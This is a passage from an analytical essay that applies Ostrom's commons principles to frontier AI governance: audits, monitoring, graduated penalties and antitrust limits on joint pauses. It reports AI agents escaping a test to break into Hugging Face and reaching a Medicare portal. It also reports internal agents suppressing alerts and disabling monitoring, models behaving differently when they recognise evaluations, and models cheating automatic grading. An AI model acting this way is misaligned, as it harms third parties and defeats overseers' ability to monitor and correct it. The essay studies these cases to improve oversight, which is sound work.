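Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains how much of that standard is missing. She examines OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, which builds on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI has begun to improve itself. The proposal's annual audits would test whether a developer follows its own safety plan, so a developer with a weak plan could pass every year. The developer would also decide what to leave out of its public reports, and the auditor would not check those omissions. Khan suggests that developers file a complete copy in confidence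 with a regulator, who could rule on disputed redactions.

Audits in Illinois will have the same weakness to the extent that auditors check a company against its own plan. The audits could still catch a company that promised a test and never ran it, and rivals that kept their own promises would want to know that.

The way auditors are paid can also affect how willing they are to find problems. The official who enforced Törbel's winter rule kept half of each fine, so he earned more by finding cows over the limit. But an auditor whom the developer selects and pays may lose next year's contract by finding too many problems. Khan notes that with only about five frontier laboratories, the government could carry out the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private profession.

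### Who noticed the break-ins

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested whether anyone was watching.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during what was supposed to be an isolated test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and before OpenAI had traced it to its own test. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that the agents were probably its own. It announced the incident the next day, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He counts 80 known incidents in all. OpenAI says that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has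 found.

News of the other incident took longer to reach the people affected. In June an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government received a report of it in September. Unless the portal's operators had noticed the intrusion themselves, they had no reason to look for damage during those three months. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* includes the hacking of an Australian government website in a wave of admissions that followed the Hugging Face disclosure. That disclosure may have led companies to search their old records or to report what they already knew.

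In both cases the harmed party is like a downstream farmer who notices that his water has not arrived. This kind of monitoring takes little effort, but it starts only after the damage is done, and only if the damage is visible. A legal deadline for reporting incidents doesn't help much either if the developer has not discovered the incident.

Even when the developer cooperates, working out what happened can take a lot of work. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examined the Hugging Face attack and reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the three investigators had six days on site in total. At one minute per item, three people reading eight hours a day would get through about 8,600 items in that time, roughly an eighth of the record. The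 team gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators.

Developers also rely on software that monitors their agents and raises alerts. In early 2026, METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system. Later that year, it spent three weeks testing OpenAI's with a Redwood employee. The testers found new weaknesses in both systems. Unlike the cows that the herdsman counted at Törbel, AI agents may be able to interfere with their own monitoring. California's lawsuit notes that OpenAI reported in early October that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

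### Why a test score is hard to read

Tests before release are meant to reveal problems before anyone gets hurt, but they work less well if a model can recognise a test. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model breaks its instructions in one task out of 1,000. Testers who set it 1,000 tasks have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one violation. If the model recognises nine tests out of ten and follows its instructions in those, the chance falls to about 10%. The testers would need ten times as many tasks to get back to 63%. A million tasks in ordinary use would still produce about 1,000 violations.

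Scores for ability are also uncertain. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's result ran from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored cheating. A model may, for example, find a shortcut that satisfies the automatic marking without doing the work. Counting such a run as a success raises the time horizon, and counting it as a failure lowers it. Either choice is defensible, because cheating of this kind takes skill but doesn't show that the model could do the job. A model's ability is therefore harder to measure than the size of a herd, which villagers can count without such wide disagreement.

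Test results also depend on how testers set up the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and only asked them questions. An agent that can run programs for hours may do things that such questions would not reveal. If developers agreed on a capability limit, a company near the limit could therefore argue for a long time about whether it had crossed it. Agreeing in advance on the tools, the time allowed and the treatment of cheating would remove part of that argument, but would not solve the problem of models that recognise tests.

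### What can be watched cheaply

Supporters of international rules on AI often reply that monitors should watch the hardware instead. A cluster of 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about 40 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes. Its owner has to buy the chips from one of very few suppliers and connect the building to the grid. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that the chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are working on, so that inspectors could later check a developer's account of its training run.

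The reply is right about large training runs. A power line is much easier to observe than a model's hidden tendencies, and no model can make its data centre look smaller. But the same building can train a model or serve customers, so an outside observer needs the developer's records to tell which it is doing. Observing hardware also reveals little about how carefully a developer tests or uses a model after training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, and satellite images would have shown nothing unusual.

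| Act | Who can see it | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Everyone | Almost none |
| Publishing a safety plan | Everyone | Almost none |
| Building a large training cluster | Chip suppliers, power companies, satellite operators | Low |
| Running a promised safety test | Staff, auditors and embedded evaluators | Moderate, if the developer opens its records |
| Using a model inside the company | Staff, monitoring software and embedded evaluators | High |
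| Misbehaving only when no test is under way | Perhaps nobody until harm occurs | Very high |

Törbel's villagers avoided a similar problem by counting cows instead of measuring the pasture. Developers could base an agreement on acts that are easy to check. For example, each might promise to give a new model to a government institute 30 days before release. The institute would record the date and every rival would see the release, so a breach would be obvious without anyone having to judge how dangerous the model was.

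Such a rule would give the institute time to test the model, but it would not cover what the developer does with the model before handing it over. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during that stage, and one of the two models in the test had not been released. Checking what a developer does then requires people inside the company who can read its records and question its staff, and so far those people are there at the company's invitation.

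## Penalties that start small, and who can impose them

If a developer promises to give a government institute each new model 30 days before release and delivers one only 20 days before, the breach is clear, but somebody still has to decide how to respond. A huge fine would be hard to justify if an engineer had misread a date. If nothing happens, though, the other developers may conclude that the promise is optional. The communities Elinor Ostrom studied usually responded to a first breach with a small penalty.

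### Why the first penalty is small

In *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, Ostrom (2009) explains that the first penalty is often too small to make cheating unprofitable. It works mainly by informing people. The offender learns that others will still trust him if he makes a token payment, and his neighbours see that breaches have consequences. If a breach went unanswered, conditional cooperators, who follow a rule only as long as most others do, would have a reason to stop.

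Ostrom's 1990 book retells a Japanese case from the political scientist Margaret McKean. Villagers entered the common land before its opening day to cut poles for their vegetables because they feared losing the crop if they waited. As a penalty for breaking the rule, they had to make a donation to the village school.

FAO's *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems* notes that people who deal with one another repeatedly can, in theory, keep an agreement without fines if each cooperates only while the others do. But their only penalty is to stop cooperating, which hurts everyone who kept the rules as well as the offender, whereas a fine hurts only the offender.

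Starting small also helps to separate mistakes from cheating. Imagine a village where 90 honest farmers each have a one in 20 chance of taking too much water by accident in any year, and ten cheats each have a one in two chance of doing it on purpose. If the guards miss no one, they catch four or five honest farmers and five cheats in a typical year, so a heavy first fine would fall on an honest farmer almost half the time. Among farmers caught two years running, only about one in 12 is honest, so a heavier second fine falls mostly on cheats.

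### Experiments with and without fines

"Covenants, without the sword, are but words," Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this claim in a laboratory. Eight participants each received tokens in every round, 25 in the main version, and divided them between a private account and a shared one. A token in the private account earned 5 points. If the group put a total of *X* tokens into the shared account, it earned

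23*X* − 0.25*X*² points,

which participants divided in proportion to their tokens.

The group does best with 36 tokens in the shared account, which then earns 324 points more than the same tokens would have earned privately. But each participant gains by adding more, because the others bear part of the loss. If all eight follow their own interest, each puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the group's extra earnings fall to 128 points, about 40% of the maximum. With 72 tokens in the account, the group earns no more than it would have privately.

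Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly. In others, participants could not talk but could pay a fee to fine one another. Others could both talk and fine, and a few could talk and then decide for themselves whether to have fines.

| Treatment | Share of the best possible surplus | Share left after fees and fines | How often participants broke agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 21% | 21% | No agreements |
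| Talking once | 55% | 55% | 25% |
| Talking repeatedly | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Fines without talking | 37% | 9% | No agreements |
| Talking once, with fines imposed by the experimenters' rules | 85% | 67% | 1% |
| Talking once, group decides against fines | 56% | 56% | 42% |
| Talking once, group decides on its own fines | 93% | 90% | 4% |

Fines alone left people worse off than no fines, because the cost of punishing outweighed the gain from better use of the shared resource. Participants mostly fined heavy users, but some fines looked like revenge. Groups that agreed on a plan and chose their own fines did best, and they rarely had to impose them.

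The last two rows need some caution because they cover few groups, and the ones that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with. The size of the temptation also matters. Mestelman (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, notes that groups that could talk reached nearly 100% of the best result with smaller endowments, but only about 60% with larger ones.

Later experiments support this. In *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), participants collected tokens on a screen, and talking helped them more than penalties did. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues found that Ostrom's approach to penalties helped inexperienced groups design wiser enforcement.

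The 1992 experiments show the value of letting people agree on penalties, but they don't test whether penalties should rise with each offence. The evidence for rising penalties comes from field studies and is moderate. In the cases Cox and colleagues reviewed, graduated sanctions were among the weaker signs of success.

### What a frontier developer faces in 2026

Outsiders can already penalise a frontier developer in several ways. Ordered roughly from mild to severe, these penalties resemble a graduated system, although no single body designed it.

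| Step | Who can take it | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Anyone | Frequent |
| Cutting off access or business | Customers, suppliers, rivals | Mostly over commercial disputes |
| Binding demands for documents | European Commission, US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Both have used them |
| Lawsuits seeking changes or penalties | FTC, state attorneys general | Several states have sued OpenAI |
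| Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | European Commission | None announced |
| Restricting or withdrawing a model | European Commission | None announced |

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now inspect models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Most fines are capped at 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

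In late August, the EU's AI Office began by asking leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a provider can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, and that the office can inspect the model itself if the answers are not enough. A company can therefore be fined for obstructing the inquiry before anyone has decided whether its model was unsafe.

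On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that enforcement always starts with requests for information but that investigations were possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Three civil society groups called for the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market, in an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

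The Commission may not be able to punish developers for the summer's break-ins. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the Commission could punish a developer for neglecting a model on sale but not for letting an unreleased one escape from a test. The argument is weaker for the Hugging Face attack, because one of the two models involved was already public.

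In the United States, the FTC has sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) first reported this in *Scoop* on 15 October, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed it to CBS News. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The subpoenas cover incidents, safeguards and marketing. The agency also plans to question senior executives under oath.

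The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It usually obtains an order forbidding the conduct, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 without paying a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken that order. American consumer law therefore has graduated sanctions, but the seven years between steps in this case is a long time when AI models change every few months.

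State penalties are small for large companies. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of its frontier law, depending on how serious it is. From January 2027, New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Such a penalty may still embarrass a company and put its breaches on record, which is much of what Ostrom thought a first penalty was for. But New York's maximum does not rise after the second violation.

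The federal task force on AI, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Force, has issued warnings without penalties. After Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, the task force's leaders announced that they would not tolerate late notification, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the reported demand specified no sanctions. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A warning is a reasonable response to a first incident that did little harm, but its effect on later incidents depends on whether companies expect a harsher response next time.

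### Eleven days' turnover

The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, equals only about 11 days' turnover. If the Commission catches half of all breaches and always imposes the maximum, a developer considering a breach faces an expected fine of about five and a half days' turnover. The Act bases the maximum on the previous financial year's turnover, so if a company's turnover has since tripled, the maximum is less than four days of its current turnover.

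The fine can hurt more than this suggests, because it is based on turnover, not profit. A company with a 10% profit margin would lose 30% of a year's profit, and a company that makes a loss would have to pay the fine from its investors' money. The €15 million alternative matters only to firms with a turnover below €500 million, and it would be ruinous for a start-up with sales of €10 million.

Whether the fine deters a breach depends on how much the company gains from it. In an invented example, a developer skips a test and releases its model two weeks early, which raises its turnover by 10% for those two weeks. Half of the extra is profit, so the gain is less than one day's turnover, and even the expected fine is enough to deter the breach. But if the early release wins customers who stay for a year, the gain rises to about 18 days' turnover, which is more than the maximum fine. A fixed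 limit on fines deters least in a close race, where a short lead may be worth the most.

Market restriction adds a penalty that grows until the developer fixes the problem. If a quarter of a company's turnover comes from a model's European customers, taking that model off the European market costs the company as much turnover as the maximum fine after about 44 days. The restriction also reduces the danger directly, at least in Europe, whereas a company can pay a fine and keep selling a faulty model. However, European customers would lose the model, and a hospital that relied on it would have good reason to object, which makes the threat of restriction less believable than the threat of a fine. If the developer has published the weights, people can also keep using their copies.

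### No penalty between rivals

Developers do not jointly apply any of these steps to each other. A farmer in Valencia could bring a neighbour before a court of fellow farmers, but a frontier developer that learns a rival has skipped a test can complain in public or report it to a regulator. It can also stop selling to the rival, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it cut off OpenAI's access to its models for breaking Anthropic's commercial terms, though it said it would keep access open for safety testing. If several developers jointly boycotted a careless one, they might break competition law.

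The White House accord of September 2026 could have filled this gap. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, the accord is a set of norms.

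The signatories have since agreed on some deadlines. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they committed on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has met the auditor deadline, so criticism could have some effect. If a company falsely told the public that it had kept the accord, the FTC might also treat the claim as deceptive. But the other signatories have not agreed to do anything to a company that falls behind.

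Without such a penalty, a careful developer has little protection against a careless one. Anthropic gave this as a reason for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. The policy had committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

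Anthropic argued that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone in those circumstances. This is a serious argument in a weakest-link problem. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

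Critics replied that the change removed the commitment just when it was becoming relevant. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. He also saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

Ostrom's work suggests another problem with Anthropic's condition, under which a developer holds back only when it is far ahead. A conditional cooperator promises to hold back as long as most others do, and every villager can make that promise at once. But at most one developer can be far ahead of all the others, and in a close race none is. If every company adopted this condition, none would pause in such a race. A pledge to pause if named rivals also pause, with a way to check that they had, would address Anthropic's worry about acting alone and give the others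 a reason to join.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

American nuclear companies built a system for policing one another after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. They realised that a second accident anywhere in the country could turn the public against all of them, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. The title of Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to this shared danger.

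INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff on loan from other companies. The teams watch people at work as well as reading documents, and INPO then grades the plant. For years its president announced the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives. A chief executive whose plant did badly had to sit among colleagues who knew that his carelessness could make them lose their own plants.

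Reactor owners also faced financial pressure. The industry's mutual insurer required members to belong to INPO and took its grades into account. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than the first layer of insurance covers. In the example of the five developers, a rule like this would raise *d*, the cost that each careless act imposes on every member of the industry.

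Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. The regulator's action gave the industry's criticism much more force.

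Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the 1980s, though the NRC had also tightened its rules, so INPO can't take all the credit.

Frontier developers share some of the conditions that made INPO work. There are only a few of them, their chief executives know one another, and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents led regulators to question its competitors too. But most American power companies in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so a plant manager who explained a safety method to another company lost no customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and staff. Nuclear companies also had a regulator that could close a plant the same day, and American AI developers have no comparable regulator. INPO kept its grades confidential, which made managers more willing to be frank, but people living near a plant couldn't see its grade.

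A similar scheme for AI would therefore need more than a promise by developers to inspect one another. Insurers could require developers to join, as the nuclear insurer did with its members. Developers could lend staff to a joint inspection team if the team had strict rules on trade secrets. A government could act on the team's reports when a company ignored them.

### Settling disputes cheaply

People will accept small penalties more readily if they can challenge them without spending much time or money. The water court in Valencia meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. Its judges are farmers elected by other irrigators. They question both sides, without lawyers, and usually decide on the spot, so a farmer who thinks a guard has fined him unfairly can contest the fine in a morning.

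AI has few procedures like this. The EU's AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These make it easier to raise a problem, but the office still has to investigate it, and the developer can challenge the outcome in court, which can take many years. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position, and the dispute over that fine ended only in 2024, when the EU's highest court ruled in Intel's favour.

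Many disputes about frontier AI are narrower than Intel's. An evaluator and a developer may disagree over whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing result. METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction at Anthropic was unjustified, but nobody can rule on the dispute. Two developers might disagree over whether an agent's attempt to leave a test counts as an incident they have to report. A small standing panel, with members acceptable to developers, evaluators and a regulator, could settle such questions within a week. It could not settle whether a model was safe enough to release, because that depends partly on how much risk the public is willing to bear.

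### When the first offence is the disaster

A village can repair the damage when someone grazes one cow too many, but an AI developer's first serious breach might help someone start an epidemic. A small penalty afterwards would be inadequate, and a large one wouldn't be much better. If the damage came to $500 billion, a company worth less than that couldn't pay for all of it, so it would have no financial reason to care about the part it could never pay.

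Ostrom's principle allows a heavy penalty for a serious first offence, so it is less lenient than this objection implies. This does not resolve cases where any penalty would come too late.

Small penalties can apply to breaches of procedure long before anyone gets hurt. A late incident report, a missed test or a monitor that somebody switched off does little harm by itself. If an accident typically follows ten such breaches, and inspectors catch one in four, they have about a 94% chance of catching at least one beforehand. They can then warn the developer, fine it if the problem recurs and stop the work if it persists. Medicare's operators might have learned of the intrusion into their portal sooner if late reports had brought an automatic fine.

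The reply assumes that inspectors can see breaches and that breaches come before accidents. But a company that hides one breach well probably hides the others too, in which case the real chance is far below 94%. And an AI agent might do something dangerous that no procedure covered, even while everyone was following the rules.

Graduated penalties are harder to apply to publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because publication may take only one step and can't be reversed. Unless the law also required tests or notice beforehand, there would be no earlier violation to penalize. Some decisions therefore need approval in advance. An American company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it starts up a reactor, but no general law in the United States or the EU requires a developer to get permission before it publishes a model's weights.

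## Who makes the rules and who bears the harm

If some AI models need approval before release, whoever chooses which ones also decides how much risk other people must bear. At Törbel, the citizens who voted on the grazing rules also owned the cows that would go hungry if the rules failed. Two of Ostrom's design principles, that people can help change the rules they live under and that governments respect their right to do so, supported each other in such cases. Villagers saw the effects of a bad rule early and bore the harm themselves, so an outside government had little reason to overrule them.

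In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom deliberately left out situations in which the users of a resource can do major harm to outsiders, as a factory does when it pollutes other people's drinking water. She also left out groups that could form a cartel, an agreement among sellers to control a market. Frontier AI has both features. An attacker can use a model against a hospital that never bought anything from the model's developer, and there are so few leading developers that a joint decision to slow down would affect most of their customers. Her evidence therefore gives little reason to expect that rules developers make for themselves would also protect the public.

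### Who drafts the rules

Outsiders have the least say in companies' own safety policies. At OpenAI, as in the release of Astra, they can only advise. Anthropic went somewhat further by creating a trust whose members own no shares in the company but can choose most of its directors. The trustees choose their own successors, however, so the public can't replace a trustee who neglects its interests.

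The EU's code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, had many more contributors. Close to 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others took part in 2024 and 2025, and 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts. Model providers had extra workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that this gave providers privileged access, although providers did have information that the drafters needed. Providers could also refuse to sign the code. Meta did so, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

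California's legislature passed its frontier AI law after the governor vetoed a stricter bill and asked a group of academics for advice. Anthropic says it proposed an early version of the law's exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million, to protect start-ups. This is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because the exemption covers Anthropic's smaller rivals but not Anthropic. Still, New York and Illinois later adopted the same threshold, so a developer's suggestion helped shape the law in three states.

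| Rules | Who wrote the text | Who else took part | Who had no vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Törbel's grazing rules | The citizens | Elected village officials | Outsiders, who bore little of the harm |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Experts the company chose to consult | Everyone outside the company |
| EU code of practice | 13 independent experts | Developers, academics, civil society groups | The general public, inside and outside the EU |
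| California's frontier law | State legislators | Academics, developers, advocacy groups | People outside California |

Developers are now trying to shape federal law as well. *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that each of the three leading developers has published a blueprint for it. ARI wants their expertise to inform the rules but wants the government to set the standards. It also argues that no current law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That criticism is fair for the American laws, but less so for the EU's.

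### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Developers have occasionally asked the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023, for example, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic uses "constitution" to mean a list of principles for training a model. The model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles, then learns from the results.

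About 1,000 American adults took part through Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis groups people who vote alike, and the organisers kept statements with broad support across the groups. This left out some basic disagreements, such as whether an AI system should put the common good ahead of individual liberty.

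The public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with the one Anthropic had written. It put more weight on impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

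The experiment showed that a company can train a model on public input without making it less capable, but companies have since made more modest use of such input. Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the experiment to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. Its own staff wrote most of the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts. In a similar exercise in 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge model responses. It compared their answers with its own rules for model behaviour, then adopted some changes and rejected others.

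Both companies asked people how a chatbot should behave, but not how dangerous a model may be before the company must hold it back. Participants also got no power to amend the rules later, which collective choice in Ostrom's sense would require. A company could, for example, let a randomly chosen panel of citizens set the level of risk at which a release needs outside approval, and promise to publish its reasons if it overruled the panel. The panel would need expert help, and it would still leave out most of the people around the world whom a model could harm.

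### The campaign to slow down together

Many people in the AI industry have asked for rules that no single company could make. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of progress across the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The letter asked for the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than a slowdown on a given date.

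The signatories cited strong competitive pressure against slowing down alone. The five developers who each gain by skipping a safety test face the same problem. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, records that OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. But OpenAI said in its statement that pacing would be needed at some point in the future.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted to start sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was beginning to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He proposed embedded evaluators first, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally agreements with authoritarian governments. The companies might limit the computing power they use for training or how far they let AI improve AI.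 He said he was not proposing a halt, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". His administration was unwilling to slow the industry as a whole, but it was willing to stop a release for security reasons. That June, it had restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6.

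Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that developers already have a strong reason to fix their models, because customers won't buy a dangerous product. This argument works when the product endangers its buyer, but it is much weaker when a product that is useful to its buyer harms someone else, for example through a cyberattack on a hospital.

Other critics accepted that AI was dangerous but distrusted the people offering to slow it. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) compared the plan to an alliance of bootleggers and Baptists, the economist Bruce Yandle's term for a coalition in which some members support a law on moral grounds and others profit from it. Baptists wanted bars closed on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers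 wanted less competition for their illegal liquor. Chinese state media complained that the group's founders had written its membership rules before announcing who would be invited.

An agreement between AI companies can benefit the companies that write it and still make other people safer, so outsiders should judge it by its terms. A limit on training would preserve the leaders' advantage if it applied equally to companies that are behind, but a rule that only the most capable models must wait for tests would give rivals time to catch up.

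### When slowing down together breaks the law

The villagers of Törbel could legally agree to graze fewer cows, but frontier developers might break the law by agreeing to release fewer models. Under the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, courts judge most agreements among rivals by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But courts condemn a few kinds outright, including plain agreements to restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause might fall into this category, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

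Safety is a doubtful defence to an antitrust claim. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition leads to better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI developers, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question.

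The risk depends on the design. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett earlier proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop certain work and other developers should pause similar work until it is safe to resume. Felstead compares the several versions they described.

| Version | Legal risk | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
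| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Uncertain, but easier to defend | One company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Developers sign a pact with one another | High | A court may condemn it outright |

A pact that followed Ostrom's advice would have clear terms, monitoring and penalties for cheating. Felstead notes that these features would also prove to a court that rivals had made an agreement. Better self-governance might therefore strengthen the case against the developers.

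A lawsuit already tests part of this. On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of all such customers, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs rely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they accept that each company may slow down on its own.

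The executives' public approval of an essay is weak evidence of a binding agreement, because none of them named a date or a limit. The plaintiffs have better evidence in a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. How much it helps them depends on whether that work covered the pace of development or only safety methods.

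If the plaintiffs won, the court would triple their damages. If it found that 20 million subscribers had each lost $1 a month in value for a year, the companies would owe $720 million. California can seek at most $1 million for each violation of its frontier law, so a developer's lawyers may worry more about joining a safety pact than about breaking a safety rule.

Competition law can also protect outsiders from companies that agree to be less careful. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean their exhaust fumes beyond what the law required. A general exemption from competition law might also protect a secret agreement among AI developers to skip the same safety test.

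### What fishers were allowed to agree

Fishers faced the same legal problem decades ago. In *Conservation through Collusion* (2004), the legal scholar Jonathan Adler describes a Gulf Coast shrimpers' association that set minimum prices. Some economists think such associations also protected young shrimp by discouraging members from catching small ones. The government prosecuted the association for fixing prices, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 1956.

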